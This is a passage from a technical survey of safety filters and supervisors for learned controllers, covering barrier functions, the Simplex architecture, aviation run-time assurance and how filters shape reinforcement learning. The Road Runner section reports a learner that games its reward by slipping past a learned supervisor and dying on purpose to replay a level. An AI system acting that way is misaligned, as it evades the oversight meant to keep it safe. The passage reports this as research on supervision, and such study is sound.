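An unexpected disturbance can push the system into a state from which no plan exists, and the basic filter then cannot return an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery mode that first finds the smallest violation of the state limits that makes a plan possible, then looks for the plan closest to the proposed action that needs no larger violation. The limits become slightly tighter towards the end of the plan, which makes the required violation shrink from step to step. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system returns to the states where the basic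 filter works if it starts within a certain region around those states.

The size of the required violation is itself a barrier function, which explains the paper's title. The tests used two simulated examples, one a vehicle. This kind of recovery helps when the machine can survive crossing a limit, such as the edge of a lane, but not when a car is already too close to a wall to stop.

### Barriers learned by neural networks

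When nobody can derive a barrier by hand and the grid would be too large, engineers can train a neural network to represent h or V without storing a value for each grid point. Borquez and colleagues trained one for a rocket with six state variables in about two hours. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) trained value functions for problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a filter for a small racing car that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input. The filter avoided collisions on tracks not used in training and on a physical car.

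A learned barrier guarantees safety only if it has been verified. The proof for barrier functions requires that every state where h ≥ 0 obeys the rule and has an available action that satisfies the condition on dh/dt. Training only reduces errors at sampled states. If the network is wrong between those states, the filter may approve an action that leads to a crash or find that no action satisfies its condition. Knoedler and colleagues add that simply penalising violations of the barrier conditions in training can produce a very small or even empty safe set.

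In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) measured how large such errors can be. They compared a standard neural barrier with a network trained to satisfy the reachability equation. Three simulated cars, described by nine state variables in total, had to stay at least 0.25 metres apart. The table shows how often each network misjudged the starting state of a run in which the filter was active. The ranges cover three settings for how fast the barrier value is allowed to fall.

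| Barrier | Wrongly rated safe | Wrongly rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural barrier | 28.2–30.8% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Network trained on the reachability equation | 0.8–2.2% | 0% |
| Same network with a correction | 0% | 6.8–16.0% |

To obtain the correction, Kim and colleagues simulated runs from 3 million random starting states and compared the network's predictions with what happened. They then chose a margin δ and counted a state as safe only if its learned value exceeded δ. This removed the dangerous errors in the test but made the filter reject more safe states. The more aggressive settings needed a larger margin.

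The correction guarantees that, among states the filter counts as safe, the probability of an unsafe one stays below a chosen level, provided the states are drawn at random in the same way as the test states. But a learned controller does not visit states at random. If the network overrates the safety of a region with high reward, training can lead the controller into it.

A verifier that calculates with ranges of values, like those described earlier, can remove this gap. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies this idea to the network and the machine's dynamics together, using linear upper and lower bounds. The method handles much larger networks than earlier tools, which passed the exact nonlinear formulas to a general-purpose logic solver. If the proof succeeds, it restores the guarantee for the modelled machine.

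Knoedler and colleagues construct a barrier function without a network. They choose any fixed controller, simulate it from the present state and record the worst value of the rule's function along the way. This worst value is a valid barrier function if the horizon is unlimited, or long enough to include the worst moment. The result depends on the chosen controller. If the controller brakes the car at 8 m/s², the method reproduces h. If it brakes at only 5 m/s², the car would need 40 metres to stop, so the present state would count as unsafe under the barrier.

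### Temporal-logic rules as barriers

The barriers described so far enforce "always" rules. A barrier can also enforce a deadline if its formula includes time. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) adds a term γ(t) that shrinks as the deadline approaches. Suppose a robot is 31 metres from a charger and must come within 1 metre of it within 60 seconds. The function h = 1 − distance starts at −30. If γ(t) starts at 30 and falls by 0.5 a second, the condition h + γ(t) ≥ 0 requires the robot to be within 31 − 0.5t metres of the charger at time t. It must therefore be within 11 metres after 40 seconds and within 1 metre after 60 seconds.

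Liu and colleagues let training choose this schedule and build the quadratic program into the controller's last layer. The controller then satisfies the formula both during and after training, provided the dynamics are known and the formula can be satisfied from the starting state. The method does not cover "until" or nested operators, so it cannot handle a rule such as "always recharge within the next 90 steps".

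Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce rules of that kind, even when the charger moves unpredictably. Their barrier is the time to spare:

b = time left − worst-case distance / guaranteed speed.

For example, a robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, and wind can slow it by 0.5, so its guaranteed speed is 1.5. The charger is 45 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second. With 60 seconds left, the worst-case distance is 45 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 metres. The trip takes at most 50 seconds, so the robot has 10 seconds to spare and can continue with its task. As this spare time, b, approaches zero, the filter steers the robot towards the charger. If the robot has several places to visit, a program finds a workable order and the filter uses the barrier with the least time to spare.

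In one simulation, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of cases across all of training. A harder formula required the robot to reach two randomly moving targets within set periods, stay at each for ten steps, and recharge regularly. The success rate for this formula was 95.2%. In both simulations, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one because it had to keep leaving the rewarding area.

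Most failures were late arrivals. When the robot's speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to meet, the program relaxes the condition as little as possible. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is at most ε/γ time steps, where ε is the amount of relaxation and γ is a constant that sets how quickly b may fall. But ε depends on what happens during the run, so the designer does not know the longest possible delay in advance. The method also assumes that the robot can change direction instantly. Extending it to a car would require a barrier that accounts for turning time.

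### Policies with several good actions

Filters that select the safe action closest to the controller's preferred action assume that the controller has only one. Some learned controllers instead assign probabilities to several manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. If the most likely manoeuvre is blocked, the closest safe alternative may be to stop in front of the obstacle, even though another manoeuvre would have worked.

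*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) treats the controller's proposals as a single probability distribution over planned paths, with one peak for each manoeuvre. The filter searches for the path with the highest probability density among those that satisfy the constraints. If one peak is blocked, the search can move to another without a separate rule for switching.

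The test used a simulated parking task with four possible parking places. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that the controller initially preferred. The table shows how many runs reached a parking place when the filters planned two seconds ahead.

| Filter | Preferred side blocked | Preferred side open |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the most likely manoeuvre | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
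| Filters each manoeuvre separately, then picks the best | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Uses the whole distribution | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

None of the three filters allowed a collision, but they differed in how often the car completed its task. With a one-second horizon, the car completed its task in 98 of the 100 scenarios under the new filter and in none under the other two.

The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, just within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step. Filtering the four manoeuvres separately took about 240 to 350 milliseconds, even in parallel.

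Unlike the filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger describe, this one does not require its plan to end in a control-invariant set, so a valid plan at one step does not guarantee a valid plan at the next. No collisions occurred in the experiment, but there is no proof that the filter always prevents them. Jun and Joa suggest adding terminal sets and backup controllers next.

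## Supervisors built without a written formula

If engineers already trust a backup controller, the supervisor can test whether that controller could still bring the machine to safety, instead of using a barrier function or automaton. The rule behind the test may be as simple as "do not hit the ground", but no written formula defines the states in which the supervisor acts. A human supervisor may work without any written rule.

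### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* combines an untrusted controller, a trusted backup and a switch between them. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later restatement, uses the example of sorting a list when engineers have proved that a slow program is correct but cannot verify a fast one. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. A simple check then shows whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter what does the fast sorting.

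A command to a machine is harder to check, because the correct command may be unknown. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command if the trusted controller could still stabilise the machine from that state. The Boeing 777 has a complex main flight controller and a simpler secondary one, which is based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years. Sha writes that the main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

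As with the car near the cliff, the supervisor must switch to the trusted controller before the machine reaches a limit. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, describes how engineers compute a *recovery region* for machines with simple enough dynamics. This region is an ellipsoid of states inside all the limits, and the trusted controller keeps the machine from leaving it. Where no precise model exists, as in many chemical plants, engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

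In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network afterwards. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup's commands during operation, so the backup doesn't need to be verified beforehand and can also be a neural network.

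Otherwise the protection depends on the proof about the backup. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard hand-derived controller as the backup for several simulated machines. It proves that the backup never moves the machine further from balance, as measured by an energy-like function, provided that a linear approximation of the machine is exact and the backup's commands stay within the motors' limits. A numerical condition in the proof holds for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone that moves in two dimensions, but fails for a drone that moves in three dimensions. The best learned controller flew that last drone without any overrides, which shows that the controller was good but does not test whether the backup would have rescued a worse one.

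### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers usually call this kind of supervision *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same method would work if the untrusted controller were a neural network instead of a pilot, because it does not depend on how the main controller works.

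Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a 5 g pull. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take during this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path meets the terrain or a buffer above it, the system starts the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents.

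The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance for aircraft with functions that engineers cannot certify in the usual way. Nagarajan, who worked on its second edition with colleagues, describes a coverage rule under which, at every operating point, some monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and some recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Designers must fill any gap or forbid operation there. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function also need the level of assurance that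 the untrusted function's job would normally require. Using a learned controller for a critical job therefore shifts the burden of certification to its supervisor.

Several teams have flown learned controllers under supervision. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used drones in place of spacecraft, with a supervisor that enforced limits on position and speed. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, supervised a neural network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. The supervisor predicts the paths of both aircraft and chooses between the network's plan and a backup planner's (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network, which tests a supervisor much better than a good network does. The abstract of another talk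 by Cofer, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, mentions a flight demonstration of run-time assurance for a collision-avoidance network.

In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against aircraft with human pilots. Safety pilots on board acted as supervisors and could disengage the AI. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Because the safety pilots never had to intervene, the dogfights gave evidence about the controllers but not about whether a pilot could have intervened in time.

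### Reading off the implied constraint

Every supervisor with a backup controller enforces a constraint, even if nobody wrote it down. The constraint is the set of states from which the backup still succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues define it as

S = {x : the backup, started in state x, never breaks the rule}.

An engineer can test whether a state belongs to S by simulating the backup from that state until the machine reaches a condition known to be safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Knoedler and colleagues do this for their barriers. Repeating the simulation from many states maps S.

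Suppose the car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 m/s², but its backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², perhaps because engineers tested it on wet roads. At speed v and braking rate b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Halving b doubles that distance, so the backup must take over twice as far from the wall.

| Speed | Backup brakes at 8 m/s² | Backup brakes at 4 m/s² |
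|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

At 20 metres per second, the weaker backup rules out distances between 25 and 50 metres, although full braking would stop the car in time from any of them. The 50-metre minimum follows from the backup's braking rate, not from a separate decision, and changes whenever someone adjusts that rate. The F-16's fixed manoeuvre probably also rules out some situations from which the aircraft could recover, since it can pull harder than 5 g.

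Adding a second backup enlarges the permitted set. If the car could also swerve past the wall from 30 metres away at this speed, the supervisor could let it continue to that point. Hobbs and colleagues mention Auto ACAS, a system for avoiding other aircraft that considers nine manoeuvres. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one is left and then use it.

The implied constraint can also be too loose, because the simulation checks only the rule the engineers gave it. A backup that stops the car on a railway crossing passes a test that checks only whether the car hits the wall. Auto GCAS therefore needs its list of situations in which it must not act.

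### Human interveners and their imitators

A human supervisor needs neither a backup controller nor a simulation. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could keep a learner from making a single catastrophic mistake, and whether a program could then take over from the person. They used three Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic:

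- In *Pong*, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, the player must not shoot its own barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, the player must not lose a life on the first level.

For about four and a half hours, a person watched a learner play a slowed-down game and blocked its catastrophic actions. Each time, a safe action replaced the blocked one, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker supervised the learner at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It blocked any action whose estimated danger exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set low to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

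In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the learner caused no catastrophes and still played well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked with other learners, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A learner that received large penalties but was never blocked kept causing catastrophes, because it gradually forgot the penalties and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn them.

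The Blocker did worse in *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment let the player repeat the first level and score more points there than on the second, so the learner could score more by getting past the Blocker. After 16 million frames, the learner did this by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger in that part of the screen.

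The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 20 per 10,000 frames to 1, compared with 50 for a learner with no supervision.

The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

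For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophic action × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. The learner tried catastrophic actions this often only because it was new. Once it had learned to avoid them, it tried them about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days of continuous watching, so a supervisor takes longer to train when its learner is safer.

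*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in current methods for training robots, a human operator generally has to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. One method, RLIF, penalizes the robot when the operator takes over, so it works even if the operator's corrections are poor. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second learning program and keeps the human as a last resort.

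### Learned recovery policies

A robot can learn a backup policy if no trusted one is available. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train one policy to pursue the task and another only to get out of danger. A *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of each action, determines when to switch between them. Its estimate, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted cost used in constrained MDPs, with a cost of 1 in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first violation. If Q exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. The critic first learns from recorded violations, which people can stage under controlled conditions, so the designer has to provide examples of failure but doesn't have to specify where danger begins.

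In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times that of the next best method.

The implied constraint is the set of states and actions for which Q is at most ε, and it depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a violation certain 30 steps later has a Q of only 0.04. A supervisor with ε = 0.1 would allow it, even if another action would have avoided the violation. With γ = 1, Q is the actual probability of a violation, and this problem disappears. The constraint also changes during training because the critic and the recovery policy both keep learning, so an action that the supervisor allows at one point may be forbidden later.

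Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the protection works only if the critic is right and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Newer methods try to improve one or the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains several critics to predict whether a four-legged robot will fail within a set number of steps, and combines their predictions pessimistically. This reduced serious failures in simulation when the terrain changed or something pushed the robot. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) bases its critic on a learned model that predicts future states.

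*SEVI* (2026) bases its recovery policy on recordings of people steering robots by remote control out of situations close to failure, 150 for each simulated task and 200 on a real robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026) recommends testing a recovery policy before relying on it, by starting it in states where the task policy is about to fail and counting how often it prevents the failure. In a study with a simulated walking robot, this success rate predicted how well the policy would later perform as a backup, while the reward it had earned in training did not. In effect, the test estimates the implied constraint from a sample of states.

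### What is lost without a formula

A reviewer can read a written formula such as "the distance to the wall never falls below zero" before the car moves, but the *Road Runner* Blocker has no formula to read. A reviewer could look through its 20,000 labelled frames or test it on new ones, but would have to think of checking the top right-hand corner, which nobody did until the learner went there.

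Because of the same gap, no one can prove that the constraint is complete. A shield's proof covers every state in its model, but a person's decisions cover only the situations that came up. In all three Atari games, the catastrophes could happen right at the start, so four and a half hours were enough to see examples. A catastrophe that was possible only on a later level would not have appeared in the data. The Simplex architecture is less affected, because engineers can prove that a backup obeys a stated rule when it starts from any state in its recovery region.

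A supervisor built without a written formula is also harder to move to another machine. The rule about the wall applies unchanged to a lorry, and an engineer can calculate the lorry's safe distances from its brakes. A map of the states from which the car's backup succeeds is useless for the lorry. The *Pong* Blocker worked with different learners because they all played the same game, but a game that looked different would have needed new labels.

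Without a formula, it is also hard to tell a mistaken intervention from a correct one. If someone stops a robot a metre from the stairs, nobody finds out whether it would have fallen. An engineer with a formula and a model can replay the situation without the intervention and check. Saunders and colleagues could measure the Blocker's failures in *Road Runner* because they had defined the catastrophe in words, as losing a life on the first level, though they had no formula for the actions that lead to it.

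Defenders of human supervision can reply that people often recognise danger they cannot define. Saunders and colleagues let the person watching decide which actions were catastrophic, arguing that a hand-written program for recognising such actions does not scale to settings with many kinds of accident. A driving instructor can see that a child is about to run into the road without being able to say which features of the scene showed it. Requiring a formula in such cases could leave the danger out of the safety constraints.

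This reply is convincing about what counts as harm, but less so about when to act. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and many dangers have to be prevented earlier. If an observer first becomes alarmed when the car is 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the alarm is justified but comes 5 metres too late. A designer can use human judgment to identify the harm and a calculation to work out how early the supervisor must act.

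### Inferring a rule from behaviour

If people can recognise danger but not define it, engineers may still be able to infer the rule from their behaviour. The developers of Auto GCAS did this to decide when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left before a recovery would have scraped the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time left isn't a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

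*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* does something similar automatically. It infers a constraint from a known reward and experts' behaviour, as in the earlier lawn example. A common version assumes that an expert chooses each permitted route with probability proportional to the exponential of its return.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lawn for a return of 5, cross a flower bed for 4, follow a path for 3 or take a road for 1. Ten experts all follow the path. The table shows how likely each expert was to follow the path under different constraints.

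| Forbidden | Probability that one expert follows the path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Lawn | 26% |
| Lawn and flower bed | 88% |
| Lawn, flower bed and road | 100% |

If only the lawn is forbidden, the probability that all ten experts follow the path is about one in 700,000. Forbidding the flower bed as well raises it to 28%, which is strong evidence for both prohibitions. Forbidding the road as well raises it to 100%, but the road's low return already explains why nobody took it. Forbidding everything the experts did not do always gives the highest likelihood, so the method needs a penalty for each added constraint or some other way to decide when to stop adding them.

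Even a correct list of forbidden routes can fit several rules. "Keep off plants", "keep off soft ground" and "stay on paving" all fit the ten demonstrations, but they differ on whether artificial turf and gravel are allowed. The assumed reward may also be wrong. If the experts avoid the lawn only because they dislike wet shoes, and the reward omits this, the method will infer a ban that does not exist, because a strong enough dislike produces the same behaviour as a ban.

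Interventions provide examples of forbidden behaviour as well as permitted behaviour, but they leave the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose an observer stops the car at 20 metres per second when it is 30 metres from the wall, and at 10 metres per second when it is 8 metres away. The observer lets it continue at those speeds from 50 and 25 metres. Two simple rules fit all four decisions:

- The distance must be at least v²/10, the stopping distance at 5 m/s².
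- The car must be at least two seconds from the wall at its present speed.

At 40 metres per second, the v²/10 rule requires 160 metres and the two-second rule only 80. Full braking at 8 m/s² takes 100 metres, so the two-second rule would let the car get too close to stop in time. If the decisions came from the backup that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of from a person, the data would support a third rule, v²/8, which reflects the backup's weak braking rather than the real danger.

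A designer can choose between two candidate rules by asking the observer about a case where they give different results, such as 40 metres per second at 120 metres from the wall. The answer helps only if the observer can judge that speed, and none of the four decisions involved it.

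## How a supervisor changes what the controller learns

A supervisor active during training also changes the learner's experience. Whenever the supervisor intervenes, the machine carries out an action the learner did not choose, and the learner has to learn from the result.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort supervisors by how they change actions. Let a be the action the controller proposes in state s, â the action the machine carries out, and A(s) the set of safe actions.

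- *Replacement* carries out â = a if a is in A(s), and â = ψ(s) otherwise. The function ψ either draws a random safe action or returns the backup controller's action.
- *Projection* carries out the closest safe action, which is the â in A(s) that minimises ‖â − a‖.
- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the controller chooses. With a finite list of actions, the probability of a safe action a becomes π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), where the sum runs over all b in A(s). Unsafe actions get probability 0.

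Suppose the car is again 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, where the barrier filter requires braking of at least 6 m/s². The learned controller chooses among five braking strengths, and 80% of its proposals are too weak. The table shows how often the car would brake at each strength.

| Braking (m/s²) | Proposed | Random replacement | Replacement by full braking | Projection | Masking |
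|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 15% | 55% | 15% | 95% | 75% |
| 8 | 5% | 45% | 85% | 5% | 25% |

Projection puts almost all the probability at the boundary of the safe set. If braking could take any value, every proposal below 6 m/s² would become exactly 6, so the learner would try that value far more often than values inside the set. A fixed backup action also concentrates experience, but on the backup action. Random replacement spreads the extra tries evenly over the safe actions, which encourages exploration but makes less use of what the controller has already learned. Masking preserves the controller's relative preferences among the safe actions, here three to one in favour of the weaker braking.

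Krasowski and colleagues noticed another drawback of projection in their experiments. Projection moves an unsafe action to the boundary of the safe set, which often leads to a state with fewer safe actions. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave the controller with almost no choice. For the car, the permitted range shrinks from 6–8 m/s² to about 7–8 m/s² within a second. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary.

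Masking is simple for a short list of actions but difficult for continuous ones. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that rescales the controller's whole output range to fit the safe range. If outputs run from −1 to 1 and only values from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, it halves every output. Both ranges have to be boxes with the same centre, so the method doesn't work for the car, whose safe braking values all lie at one end of the range.

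### What to record after an intervention

Most learners store each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and later train on these records. After an intervention, the designer has to decide which action to store. If the controller proposes to coast and the filter brakes at 6 m/s², there are four options:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Coast | r |
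| Proposed action with penalty | Coast | r minus a penalty |
| Executed action | Brake at 6 m/s² | r |
| Both | One record for each action | r minus a penalty for coasting, r for braking |

The reward r and the next state always come from what the car really did.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends using the executed action to train the *critic*, the network that estimates how good each action is. Otherwise, it argues, the critic attributes outcomes to actions the machine never carried out. But the proposed action also works if the learner treats the supervisor as part of the environment. Proposing to coast in this state then has the consequence that the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the critic learns the value of proposing an action instead of carrying it out.

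Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that their data come from the current policy, but an action substituted by the supervisor does not. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as DQN and SAC, can learn from actions chosen in other ways. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy.

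In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner always updates its estimate for the executed action. It can also update its estimate for a refused action, using either a punishment or the reward that the executed action earned. If the controller ranks three actions and the shield refuses them all, the learner can update four estimates after one step: three for the refused actions and one for the executed action. In the larger of their two grid worlds, only a learner with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path. Learners that proposed one action at a time or received punishments settled on worse paths.

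### Why refused actions can look equally good

Projection changes coasting, braking at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s² into braking at 6 m/s², so all three actions earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. Aliasing hampers algorithms that improve a policy by following the slope of the critic's estimate.

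Suppose the best braking strength in this state is 7 m/s² and the controller proposes 3. The car brakes at 6 whether the proposal is 2, 3 or 4, so all three have the same value. The slope is therefore zero, and the controller keeps proposing 3. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated four-rotor drone. After 50 policy updates, the proposed action was still outside the safe set, and projecting it did not give the best safe action.

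A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared correction:

penalty = w · ‖a − â‖².

The penalty gives refused proposals different values, so the controller moves from 3 towards 6. Once it reaches the safe range, the ordinary reward can lead it to 7. In principle the penalty need not reduce the controller's reward, because the controller can always propose the action that the filter would have substituted. But a controller that still explores at random sometimes oversteps the boundary and is penalized, so a large w can keep it further from the boundary than safety requires.

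Designers can also make the projection the policy's last layer, so that training accounts directly for the filter's effect. The critic then only has to rate safe actions. But changing the proposal from 3 to 4 still leaves the executed action at 6, so the slope is now zero inside the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable return. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, possibly because in the other design an imperfect critic may still have a slope where an exact one would be flat. With suitable penalties, the built-in projection matched or outperformed the other design.

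### When learning still converges

Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge to the best policy in any ordinary MDP. The proof still applies under a supervisor if the supervisor and the environment together form an MDP. For replacement, Krasowski and colleagues write the new transition probabilities as

T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if a is in A(s), and otherwise Σ ψ(b|s) T(s, b, s′),

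where ψ(b|s) is the probability that the supervisor substitutes action b. The reward changes in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues identify two conditions for this to work.

First, the learner must have access to any supervisor state that affects what happens next. For the tank's shield, that state is how long the valve has kept its setting. If the learner's input leaves this out, proposing "close" in what looks like the same state sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does not. The shield still protects the tank, but the convergence proof no longer applies. The learner needs no extra input if the current observation already determines everything the shield needs.

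The other condition is that the supervisor chooses replacements by a fixed rule. The rule may be random, but its probabilities must not change over time. A recovery policy that keeps learning during training breaks this condition, and so does a person who becomes more cautious after a near miss. The learner's earlier records then reflect a rule that the supervisor no longer follows.

Convergence under a supervisor does not by itself make the final policy a good one, since the supervisor may forbid useful actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that nothing is lost with a *perfect* filter, one that refuses an action only if it could take the system out of the largest control-invariant set. The argument has two parts:

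1. A perfect filter never changes a policy that is already safe, so every safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it.
2. Any other policy, once filtered, carries out only safe actions. It therefore cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

The best return with the filter thus equals the best return of any safe policy. The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. With a more restrictive filter, the learner can at most find the best policy that the filter permits. For example, if the filter relies on the backup that brakes at 4 m/s², the controller can never learn to brake as late as the car's brakes allow.

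The theorem also covers only the final result of an algorithm that converges, and deep reinforcement learning seldom has a convergence guarantee. The theorem is therefore consistent with the work of Markgraf and colleagues. A filter can leave the best achievable return unchanged and still shrink the gradient that a learner needs to find it.

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on two simulated car tasks, driving to a goal among four pillars and following a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Their stricter filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car then reached a known safe state, such as a stop. With this filter, no violations occurred in either task in five training runs. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner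 whose run ended at each violation.

The filtered learners' final returns matched or exceeded those of the other two. In the circle task, the stricter filter also made learning much faster, probably because it prevented many useless crashes from fast driving near the wall. The effect was smaller in the goal task, where the shortest path often avoided the obstacles.

### Controllers that depend on their supervisor

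A controller can perform very well under supervision and still be dangerous without it. If the learner records the actions it proposes, with no penalty when the filter overrides them, a car that coasts towards the wall earns the same reward as one that proposes the filter's braking itself, so training does not favour either policy. Without the filter, the coasting car hits the wall after 1.5 seconds.

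Masking has the same weakness. In the braking table, the executed actions depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two safe strengths, so the reward doesn't train the controller to reduce the 80% probability it assigned to the other three. Once the mask is removed, the controller can take those actions again, with whatever probabilities the network gives them.

Punishing a learner for every refused action makes unsafe actions in its final policy less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the policy may still contain them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Oh and colleagues' theorem likewise covers only the controller together with the same filter.

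If a filter is added only after training, the controller may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which can make the machine jerk back and forth or drift far from the intended behaviour. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the controller learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

Other methods try to make the controller safer on its own. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) trains a controller on recorded demonstrations, alternating between updates that improve task performance and updates that move the controller's actions towards the filter's corrected versions. The textbook describes a similar method for reinforcement learning that includes the size of the filter's corrections in the training objective.

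A low rate of interventions late in training is encouraging, but it reflects only the states the controller visited. A designer would need separate evidence before removing the supervisor, such as a proof that the network itself chooses only safe actions.

### An early benchmark and later comparisons

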